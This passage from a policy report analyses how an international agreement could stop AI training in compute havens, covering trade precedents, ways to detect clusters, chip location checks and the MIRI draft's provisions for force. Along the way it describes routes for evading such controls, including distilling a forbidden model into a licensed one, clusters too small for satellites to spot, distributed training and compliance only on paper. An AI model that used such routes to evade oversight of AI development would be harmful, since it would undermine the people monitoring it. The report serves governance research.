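Small states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, which would save them the cost of hiring specialists. They would still have to punish violations themselves. States with leading developers would use their own inspectors, so that fewer foreigners learned the developers' trade secrets. But the organization would then rely on the United States and China to supervise the companies that matter most.

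### What certification would miss

To enforce an import ban, members must know where a model was trained. They could require sellers of AI models and services to show a facility license, a run approval and a *hash*, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. This could work for a chatbot sold under its developer's name. But if a carmaker used a haven's model to design an engine, nothing in the engine would reveal it. A developer could also have the forbidden model write training examples for a smaller one in a licensed datacenter, then sell the smaller model with valid documents.

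Climate policy has the same difficulty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that two identical products from one country can have caused very different emissions. In a 1993 decision listed by UNEP, the Montreal Protocol's parties considered whether they could ban products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. They never imposed such a ban, and Barrett says it proved unnecessary. A licensing agreement could likewise leave out goods made with AI and ban only models and AI services from uncertified states. That would be easier to enforce, but it would put little pressure on a host whose income comes mainly from oil and gas.

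World trade law is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions could qualify under existing exceptions for safety and national security. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) might still ask how important the goal is, how much the measure helps, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder one is reasonably available. An agreed international standard would help members answer these questions. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably broke trade rules against discrimination, but as of 1999 nobody had challenged it.

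A dispute over shrimp is a closer precedent. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the goal but faulted the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. It accepted a more flexible version in 2001. Certifying only whole states could draw the same objection. Members would face less legal risk if they also accepted models from an inspected datacenter in an uncertified state.

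Import bans have little effect on a developer that publishes its weights, since it may have no sales to lose. People in member states could download the model within hours. Members could forbid companies to use it, and most large companies would probably obey, but copies would remain. A ban also would not affect a model that its owner keeps private, such as one that a fund uses for trading or a government uses for espionage.

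Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military and intelligence purposes, so a host could describe a forbidden run as a defense project. To prevent havens, an agreement would have to limit every large run, whatever its purpose, which would make it much harder to negotiate.

### Four regimes that faced outsiders

Older agreements have used trade, finance and access to ports to put pressure on states that stay out or ignore the rules.

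| Regime | Pressure | Participation or compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ban on trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties | 24 countries in 1987, later every UN member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on trade in the more dangerous listed chemicals with non-parties | 193 parties, with four UN members outside |
| Financial Action Task Force | Public lists of states with weak controls on money laundering | 36% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012, 76% in 2022 |
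| Ship safety treaties | Inspection and detention of ships in foreign ports | Parties register about 99% of the world's shipping tonnage |

#### The Montreal Protocol

UNEP's *Article 4*, in its original 1987 wording, required parties to the Montreal Protocol to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export them to non-parties either. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that, under the treaty, rich countries had phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1995 and the whole world by 2010.

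The trade ban probably contributed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that it stopped industries from moving to a non-party while still selling to the parties. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced each other. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an earlier version as evidence that, because of the ban, early members led others to join.

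But the treaty had other advantages. Industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and most countries expected the benefits of the cuts to exceed the costs. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch found that national income and preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts of the late 1980s. They suggest that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative. Their evidence covers only the first cuts, so it cannot show whether later members would have joined without the trade ban.

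A chip-based agreement would resemble the Montreal Protocol in that supply is concentrated and members want to stop production from moving elsewhere. But frontier training, unlike CFCs, has no substitute that would satisfy a developer under a halt. A trade ban would also hurt a host more slowly, because the host can keep training for years on the chips it has, whereas owners of refrigerators and air conditioners needed fresh CFCs as the old ones leaked out.

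#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and sorts chemicals into three lists by their danger and civilian uses. Parties may never send chemicals on the first list, the most dangerous, to non-parties. Since 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in chemicals on the second list, including one used in some inks and to make mustard gas. Chemicals on the third list, which have large civilian markets, can still go to non-parties if the receiving government certifies their use.

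The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. It is hard to say how much the convention's limits on trade with non-members increased membership, because most states had no such weapons and gave up little by joining. The limits did not persuade Egypt, Israel or North Korea, which have stayed out for security reasons. A host state that wants frontier AI for its armed forces would probably resist trade pressure too.

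Like a chip-based agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention controls goods with both civilian and dangerous uses and allows inspections. It promises parties free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, but a group of mostly Western exporters kept its own controls, and Iran and other parties complained that this broke the promise. Host states might similarly lose trust in a chip-based agreement if the United States kept its chip controls after they joined.

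#### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members founded by the G7 in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and evaluates countries' laws and how well they work. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and those with the worst on a "black list". The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but banks check customers from listed countries more closely or refuse them. An International Monetary Fund working paper from 2021 estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of its economic output on average.

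The lists can influence wealthy states that depend on foreign business. The UAE went on the grey list in March 2022 and came off in February 2024, after strengthening supervision and its cooperation with foreign investigators. But laws have improved much more than their enforcement. The Task Force's own 2022 report found that 52% of the countries assessed had the laws needed to identify who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. Trager and colleagues, who cite the overall compliance figures, warn that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

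A chip-based agreement could publish similar lists, and lenders might then charge more for a datacenter in a listed state. It would have less leverage mainly because banks need access to foreign payments every day, while datacenters don't need new chips that often. The nearest equivalent in AI is network access to members' models and cloud services, which members can also withdraw at once.

#### Open ship registries

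An *open registry* lets foreign owners register ships under its flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 45% of the world's tonnage, much of it foreign-owned. Owners choose them for low taxes, cheap crews and convenience as well as light regulation. Some open registries have good safety records, and owners who want to avoid rules often choose smaller registries. The European Union, for instance, requires ships under its members' flags to go to approved scrapyards, so some owners switch to flags such as Comoros shortly before a ship's last voyage.

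Near-universal membership has not prevented this, because the state that registers a ship earns fees from the owner it is supposed to supervise. Port inspections partly make up for it. European inspectors check ships whatever their flag, detain the ship in about 4% of inspections, and inspect ships from poorly performing registries more often. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, pollution rules for oil tankers spread in a similar way because coastal states had reason to keep out tankers that did not meet the standard.

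A compute haven would earn money from developers much as a ship registry earns it from shipowners, so it would have the same reason to be lenient. Members could copy the port inspections by checking every model sold in their markets, even those from certified states. But these checks would miss any model that a developer profits from without selling it, whereas a ship has to enter port to make money.

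Taiwan is a further problem for any agreement modeled on UN treaties, because it makes most AI chips but is not a UN member and cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Harack (2024) points out in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that certification does not require a treaty. A body that certified jurisdictions could therefore include Taiwan without deciding whether it is a state, as the WTO does by admitting it as a customs territory. China would have to accept that arrangement.

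### What members can offer

Threats alone may seem unfair to a poor state that did little to cause the problem. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's parties created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. It started with $160 million for three years and would grow by $80 million if China and India joined. Both did within two years. Barrett thinks payments make sanctions fairer but cannot replace them, because someone must still make the rich countries pay. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) names equity, flexibility and accountability as the principles behind the treaty's success.

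Better market access can also be a reward. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalized trade ratified the protocol's amendments faster. This is a correlation, and governments that favor open trade may also favor treaties.

A licensing agreement has several things to offer hosts, and members can take some of them back more easily than others.

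| Offer | What the host gains | If the host breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed chip deliveries | A growing AI industry | Members can stop new deliveries but not recover old ones |
| Access to members' best models | Advanced AI without training it | Members can cut access the same day |
| Facility licenses for existing sites | Lawful operation and safer loans | The authority can withdraw them |
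| Investment in power and datacenters | Jobs and infrastructure | Members lose most of the money already spent |
| A vote on the rules | Influence over limits and fees | Other members can suspend it |

Access to models is the safest offer for members, because it doesn't give the host any computing power. Hosts may want more, because many governments want a supply of AI that no foreign power can restrict, as they do with energy or food. Leicht explains in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a service that depends on one foreign developer falls short of that. Members would still like to be able to withdraw access, which is the risk hosts want to avoid. A long contract, with an independent panel to decide whether a breach justifies cutting access, could bring the two sides closer.

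Chips are a more attractive offer to hosts, but supplying them is more dangerous for members. Leicht describes an OpenAI project in Britain as a narrow deal, with about 20,000 H100-equivalents reserved for particular public-sector uses. At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. Members should therefore deliver chips in yearly batches, and only to datacenters that already have a facility license.

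Licensing a host's existing datacenters could be the cheapest way to persuade it to join. A host that has already paid for datacenters may fear that joining would make them worthless. If the host declares them by a fixed date, the authority could license them all to run finished models and still require approval for each large training run. Without a deadline, a host could complete a forbidden run first and join afterward.

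Investment would mean more to Kazakhstan than to the Gulf states, which have plenty of capital but are short of chips. Members would also have to avoid offering the best terms to the states that hold out longest. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons, and it tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. Nuclear suppliers still exempted it from their trade restrictions in 2008. Other governments could conclude that a large enough country can refuse to join and still get the benefits.

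Giving host states a vote would cost members little money, but they would give up some control. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and balancing these with a voice for states without frontier AI. The agreement could also reserve seats for hosts, but it should not allocate them by the number of chips a state holds, because that would encourage states to buy more.

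### The host's case for staying out

A host government could reasonably object that the rules would lock in other countries' lead. Under the MIRI draft, the dozens of large models already trained would remain, most made by American and Chinese companies, while a newcomer could never train its own. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse a run in the Gulf, but Gulf inspectors could not refuse one in California or Shanghai. India made a similar argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A scheme that licensed frontier runs everywhere under the same test would be easier to defend than a halt, provided applicants from host states won approval.

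Hosts that have already accepted American conditions on their chips have a weaker case for objecting on grounds of sovereignty. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated those conditions and can hope to renegotiate them, whereas a treaty would give foreign inspectors a standing right to enter. A host may also worry that inspectors will report what they learn about its intelligence services or its customers. Local staff could carry out routine checks under international supervision, but outsiders would still need to be able to verify their work.

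The development argument depends on what the agreement forbids. A datacenter that serves finished models can create much the same construction work and electricity demand as one that trains them, and both a licensing scheme and a halt on training would allow it. Most hosts would therefore lose little under licensing. They would lose more under a halt, because it would also remove the chance to build a frontier developer at home. That chance is small for a state with few AI researchers, but Abu Dhabi has spent heavily on it.

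Distrust of the leading states is harder to answer. Washington has announced chip rules and abandoned them within months, and Leicht notes that some countries now want to reduce American influence over their supply chains. American officials have said they want the world to run on American AI. A host could suspect that a safety agreement would serve the same purpose by making every country rent its models from a few American companies. Members could reduce that suspicion by binding themselves first. They would have to submit their own largest training runs, including military ones, to the same authority and publish the approvals and refusals for each country.

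Some governments don't believe that large training runs are dangerous enough to justify a licensing agreement. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against non-members that are free riders, meaning states that want the benefit but leave others to provide it. Members would reply that a model trained in a haven could harm them whatever the host government believes. That reply is strong if the evidence of danger is strong, so open research on the risks, with scientists from host states taking part, may do as much as money to persuade states to join.

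### Signs that a state has joined only on paper

A reluctant host may join for the chips and then enforce as little as possible. Several signs would justify a closer look:

- **An idle regulator.** The law exists, but the office that enforces it has few technical staff, has refused no applications and has fined nobody.
- **A short register.** The state declares fewer chips than suppliers say they delivered, and cannot explain the difference.
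- **Broad exemptions.** The rules leave out the armed forces, state-owned companies, special economic zones or data embassies.
- **Slow access.** Inspectors wait weeks for visas, or see only the buildings that the host has prepared.
- **New arrivals.** Developers that failed to get approval elsewhere open subsidiaries in the state after it joins.
- **Convenient timing.** Cooperation improves before each chip delivery and declines afterward.

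None of these is proof. A small state may have refused no applications because it received only three, and a new regulator will have few staff at first. Exemptions and missing chips are more serious, since even in a well-meaning state, a forbidden training run could take place in a building the law doesn't cover. The authority could first ask for an explanation, then hold back the next batch of chips, and finally withdraw certification.

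A state can break an agreement's rules for years and remain a member, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration and spent years asking about them. In April 2017 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the government responsible that October. The other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021.

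## Finding an unlicensed cluster and responding to it

Syria's membership gave inspectors a right to ask questions and visit sites, even when its answers were false. Inspectors would have no such right in a non-member state, so members that suspected a forbidden training run there would have to find the cluster from outside, judge what it was doing and choose a response, perhaps with the run already under way.

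### What outsiders can see

Investigators can look for an unlicensed cluster's datacenter or track its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips, because few companies make them and a secret datacenter may be hard to find. But tracking works best for chips that investigators have followed from the factory. A non-member may hold chips that arrived years before the agreement, so members would need to look for datacenters too.

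A large datacenter has to get rid of heat, and satellites can distinguish it from a warehouse mainly by its cooling equipment. It usually also has a substation and heavy power lines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider satellites reliable for sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but think they may fail below that. The hypothetical non-member's 100,000 B200s would need about 200 megawatts if each used as much power as a GB300, so members would probably notice the site during construction.

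Infrared images can suggest whether a site is running, since chips that work around the clock may keep a datacenter within a narrow temperature range all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that AI datacenters can be distinguished from ordinary ones by satellite, and think datacenters may be confused with other industrial buildings.

Electricity use is a similarly limited way to find a cluster. Scher and colleagues note that aluminum smelters and desalination plants draw about as much power as the largest datacenters, and suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure nobody has converted it. Inspectors could not do this in a non-member state, though they could watch for new transmission lines, which show up even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would also involve visible construction. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which many factories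 use.

Outside measurements also don't reliably show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a datacenter's work by its power use if a capable state wanted to disguise the work. Members could therefore know about a site for years and still not notice when a forbidden training run began.

Sales records can reveal much smaller clusters, because a seller in a member state knows who ordered the chips. The records become less useful after the first sale. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when investigators know who owns the chips, they may not know which building holds them.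 The datacenters Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites and an intelligence service could find more.

Informants are the only outside source likely to know what a cluster is training. Engineers, technicians and suppliers learn something about a large run. The MIRI draft obliges members to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a narrower measure, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, as Senator Warner's office (2026) announced. Informants could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill gives officials up to 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report. If an informant reported a 64-day training run on its first day, officials could wait until four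 days before the run ended to open an investigation and still meet that deadline.

Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to exaggerate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted making them up.

Looking for large buildings would not be enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that training spread over many sites could escape satellite and power monitoring, and that investigators would therefore also need chip tracking, financial records and informants.

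The sizes in this table mostly follow Scher and colleagues' ratings, which assume that the state being checked has joined the agreement. Detection would probably be worse in a non-member state.

| Evidence | What it can show | Smallest cluster | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A datacenter and its cooling equipment | About 10,000 H100s, sometimes 1,000 | An ordinary datacenter or factory |
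| Power use | A large load | About 10,000 H100s | A smelter, desalination plant or bitcoin mine |
| Sales records | The first buyer and delivery address | About 16 H100s | Chips in storage or already resold |
| Location checks | The rough location of a chip | One chip, if it supports the check | A lawful owner in the same area |
| Informants | The purpose of a cluster | Any size | A mistake or an invented story |

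Even in member states, where reporting is mandatory and governments have police powers, MIRI's plan allows 100 days to register every cluster above 100 H100s and two years for the smallest clusters.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

False alarms matter most when unlicensed clusters are rare. Suppose 1,000 industrial sites in non-member states could be datacenters, and ten of them hold unlicensed clusters. Suppose also that analysts of satellite images correctly flag nine of the ten, but wrongly flag 5% of the other 990, or about 50 sites. Only about 15% of the flagged sites would then hold an unlicensed cluster.

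Now suppose the analysts check sales records for all 59 flagged sites, and the records link half of the real clusters to AI chips but wrongly link 1% of the other sites. On average, 4.5 real clusters and 0.5 false alarms remain, so a site flagged by both checks is about 90% likely to hold an unlicensed cluster. But the two checks together miss more than half of the ten unlicensed clusters. Investigators might treat the first list as enough reason to ask questions, and require the second before imposing sanctions.

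The calculation assumes that the two sources make unrelated errors. If analysts searched the sales records only for evidence that supported their suspicions, the second check would add much less.

### Location checks on chips

Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places can help to prove where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes a 4-millisecond round trip must be within 400 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could not reply to a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer.

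The chip signs each answer with a secret key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart call protecting that key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think current chips probably need better protection against tampering.

The larger limitation for a licensing agreement is that a location check only detects chips in the wrong place, and a compute haven may hold its chips lawfully. If a supplier legally shipped 1,000 H100s to Brazil, the check would confirm that they were in Brazil and find no violation, whatever they were training. The check would help if the export license named one building, or if chips sold to a member later turned up in a haven. It would not help with older chips that lack the feature, or with Chinese chips whose makers refused to add it.

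The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks part of American export law. Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared it for the final version, which Congress still had to pass.

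Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chips as ways companies could comply. MIT Technology Review considers chip signals the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found in September that they would also be the cheapest.

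The chip industry and the bill's supporters still disagree about whether signals would work at scale. In March the American semiconductor industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Trade associations want validation at worldwide scale before the law applies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence.

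Nvidia may now supply some of that evidence. On 30 November it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track where Nvidia's processors are. Eastland reports that the records would be available for American government audits. Even if the software works with cooperative customers, that would not show that it can resist a state trying to defeat it.

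The strongest objection to the bill is that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that rely on the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A check that only measures reply times gives attackers less to exploit than a remote off switch would, but it also gives members less power, because the bill would let them locate a diverted chip but not disable it.

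### What the MIRI draft provides for non-members

The MIRI draft provides no inspection rights in non-member states. Only members must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours, explain it within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. For non-members, the draft relies on supply limits, intelligence and, as a last resort, force.

Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. They could sell non-members other advanced chips only if the agreement's technical authority authorized and tracked the sale. Customers from non-members could still rent chips inside member states, where the authority would monitor their use. The drafters add that members could ban these rentals, and non-members' access to their AI models, if necessary.

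Under the draft, members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-members. The Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could ask a non-member for information but could not compel an answer.

Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, whether or not it has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits or is about to start. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, disabling facilities and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

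Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and members must limit harm to civilians where practical. They may not use it to take territory or change a government. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits. It must end the action once the forbidden work has ceased or the owner has surrendered the chips. Other members promise not to retaliate.

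This power is broader than it first appears, because the draft defines any unauthorized development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a modest translation model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP could therefore meet the test. The proportionality requirement should rule out an airstrike on that company, but the draft does not say so.

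One member can also act before the others have agreed. The Executive Council reviews each action afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

A state that leaves the agreement remains subject to Protective Actions. It must also give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

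### Responding during a 64-day run

The non-member with 100,000 B200s needs 64 days for a run the size of Grok 4's, but would pass a limit of 10^26 FLOP after 13 days. Suppose members learn on day 7 that training has begun, which is optimistic, and respond as follows.

| Day | Step | Share of run complete | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Inquiry and an offer of licensing | 11% | No answer or access within five days |
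| 12 | End of chips, parts and software support | 19% | No drop in the site's power use or heat |
| 17 | Sanctions | 27% | Training continues two weeks later |
| 31 | Disruption or force | 48% | Training resumes there or elsewhere |

#### Inquiry and an offer of licensing

The agreement's authority could ask the host government what the cluster is for, while a member that has good relations with the host asks privately. They could use the draft's five-day deadline, although the host would have no duty to meet it. They could also contact the datacenter's operator and chip supplier, who may have more to lose than the host, though they may also know less about the cluster's purpose.

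The request should specify that the developer would save its unfinished model to preserve the work already done and pause training, inspectors would visit, and the site could then receive a facility license to run existing models. At the earlier figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, equipment for a 200-megawatt site costs about $10 billion and loses roughly $5.5 million in value each day. Members could offer to pay the developer about $77 million for the value lost during a two-week pause, though paying too readily might encourage others to start forbidden runs.

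A host that admits inspectors can clear up a mistaken suspicion within days. A refusal is weak evidence of unlicensed training, because the site might hold military secrets or the host might object to inspections on principle. A promise to pause training means little unless members can check it through inspectors or reliable logs. A drop in power use would not be enough, because the operator might have stopped some other work.

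#### An end to chips, parts and software support

Exporting governments can order their companies to stop deliveries, repairs and software updates within a day, but the cluster could finish its run without them. At the failure rate assumed earlier, fewer than 2% of the chips would fail in 64 days, delaying the run by less than a day.

Under the MIRI draft, members would also have little left to cut off at this step, because they would already be refusing to sell AI chips to any non-member. They could threaten to withhold only parts, support, other chips and remote services. An agreement that let members sell AI chips to cooperative non-members would give members a stronger threat, but it would also let those non-members build larger clusters.

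Foster wants a faster tool and, according to Infobae, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have operating licenses and verify them before connecting. If each license lasted a week, exporters that refused renewal on day 12 could stop every chip by day 19. The feature would have to be built in before delivery or added later, so it could not stop a cluster already running without it. Many governments would also hesitate to buy chips that Washington could switch off.

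#### Sanctions

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. It can do so quickly when its permanent members agree, as it did five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Large economies can also act on their own. Western governments began freezing about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Neither set of sanctions produced quick compliance. North Korea tested more weapons, and Russia continued the war. Iran accepted detailed limits on its nuclear program in 2015, almost nine years after the Security Council first imposed sanctions over it. A government that wants a model badly enough can tolerate 64 days of frozen assets and then negotiate once it has the model.

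Sanctions may work better as a threat made before training starts. Gulf states have large investments in member countries, and Gulf developers need foreign customers. If members announced which assets they would freeze, a host could weigh that loss before it allowed the run. Members should also say what would end the sanctions, because a host that expects them to continue even if it stops the run has no reason to stop it.

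#### Disruption or force

Only a few states could disrupt a well-protected datacenter from abroad, and the fastest methods need long preparation. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It took years to develop, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching uranium. Members that waited until day 31 to start looking for a way into a datacenter would probably be too late.

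A military with forces nearby could carry out an airstrike within days. Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf showed that such buildings are vulnerable. But a developer with a recent copy of its unfinished model could resume training on other chips, so the strike would stop the run only if no replacement cluster of similar size was available.

The 64-day schedule is too fast for careful diplomacy, so members would have to do most of the work earlier. A 200-megawatt site is visible during construction, and members could make their inquiry and licensing offer then, before the developer has a half-finished model to protect. They could also agree in advance on what evidence each step requires. Without this preparation, any delay of a few weeks would mean that the training run ended before members decided whether to use force.

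A small cluster gives members even less time. A thousand H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and satellites might never identify the site. Members would probably learn of the run from an informant or from the finished model, when it would be too late to stop the training.

### Two arguments for deterrence by force

Two other proposals treat attacks on datacenters as part of AI policy. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* in March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if built with current methods. He called for a worldwide limit on training, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for tracking every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".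 He thought they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the limit, and should accept some risk of nuclear war.

The conclusion follows if the premise is right, because even a terrible war would leave survivors, but the argument weakens quickly if the danger is smaller or less certain. Someone who thinks a particular run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction would have to weigh that against the chance that a strike starts a nuclear war. Yudkowsky does not base his argument on the odds for an individual run, because he thinks nobody can tell in advance which run will be fatal.

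In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence between rival great powers that they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could respond with anything from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacenters. They argue that something like this deterrence already exists, and that states could make it more stable by clarifying how they would escalate and by building datacenters away from cities.

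Their proposal needs no agreement and no training limit. Each state decides for itself which projects threaten it. That suits two rivals with large frontier projects, since each has something to lose, but it is a poor fit for a compute haven. Although a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would breach the MIRI draft, it would not give a small state dominance over anyone, so under their proposal the great powers might ignore it.

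The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. The threatened nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, relying on uncertain intelligence about an unfinished model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, but two governments could classify the same project differently. A published limit and a shared procedure, as in the MIRI draft, would make misunderstandings between members less likely, though a non-member might still reject both.

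### Objections to using force

#### The UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on self-defense and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require members to act first. But a training run is not an armed attack, and even when the threat is an armed attack, many governments reject a right of self-defense before the attack has begun.

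Members cannot solve this by agreeing among themselves, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it, and the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

Supporters of force have a better legal argument if they go through the Security Council, which can act against any "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state, including those outside the weapons treaties, to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution could forbid large unapproved training runs everywhere. The United States and China could propose it together, but Russia, France and Britain also have vetoes. If the Council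 refused to act, a strike would probably be illegal, even if the fear behind it were well founded.

#### Escalation

The host or its allies may retaliate. The draft's promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it would not restrain the host or a nuclear-armed ally outside the agreement. Military action can also rule out other responses, such as inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq over its obstruction of weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

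MIRI's drafters reply that clear limits make escalation less likely, because a host that knows the attack will stop when training stops has less reason to fear an invasion. They also think that stating the threat openly makes it more effective, so members would rarely have to carry it out. This is plausible for a weak host without powerful allies, but less so for the UAE or Qatar, which host American forces and American companies' chips. Washington has other ways to press those governments, and both would probably doubt a threat to bomb them.

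Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and eight months later they were at war with Iran. This suggests that a state using limited force cannot count on deciding when the conflict ends. It does not prove that a strike on a datacenter would lead to a wider war, because other disputes also contributed to the war with Iran.

#### Mistaken identification

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory, one of Sudan's main sources of medicine. American officials said the factory was linked to chemical weapons, citing a soil sample collected nearby. They never published convincing proof, and many later investigators doubted the claim.

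A datacenter would be easier to recognize than a chemical weapons plant, but it would be harder to tell what it was being used for. The same building can train a forbidden model, serve a permitted one or run the computer systems of a country's hospitals. Destroying it could therefore harm people far from the site, even if the attackers had correctly identified the cluster.

The best safeguard is to give the host a chance to disprove the accusation. Members could show it their evidence, propose inspectors from a country it trusts and accept a pause while they check. For the most serious steps, members could require agreement between at least two independent sources. A host could use these safeguards to stall until the run finishes. Members would have to weigh the risk of acting on a false accusation against the risk of letting the run finish, and their decision should depend on the size of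 the run. Waiting is easier to defend for a run of 10^24 FLOP than for one far beyond any existing model.

#### Copies of the weights

An attack on a datacenter does not remove weights that someone has already copied elsewhere. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a 10-gigabit link could send it abroad in under half an hour. If the developer sent out a copy on day 30, someone else would still have a partly trained model after members destroyed the site on day 31. If members waited until day 65, the developer could have sent out the finished model.

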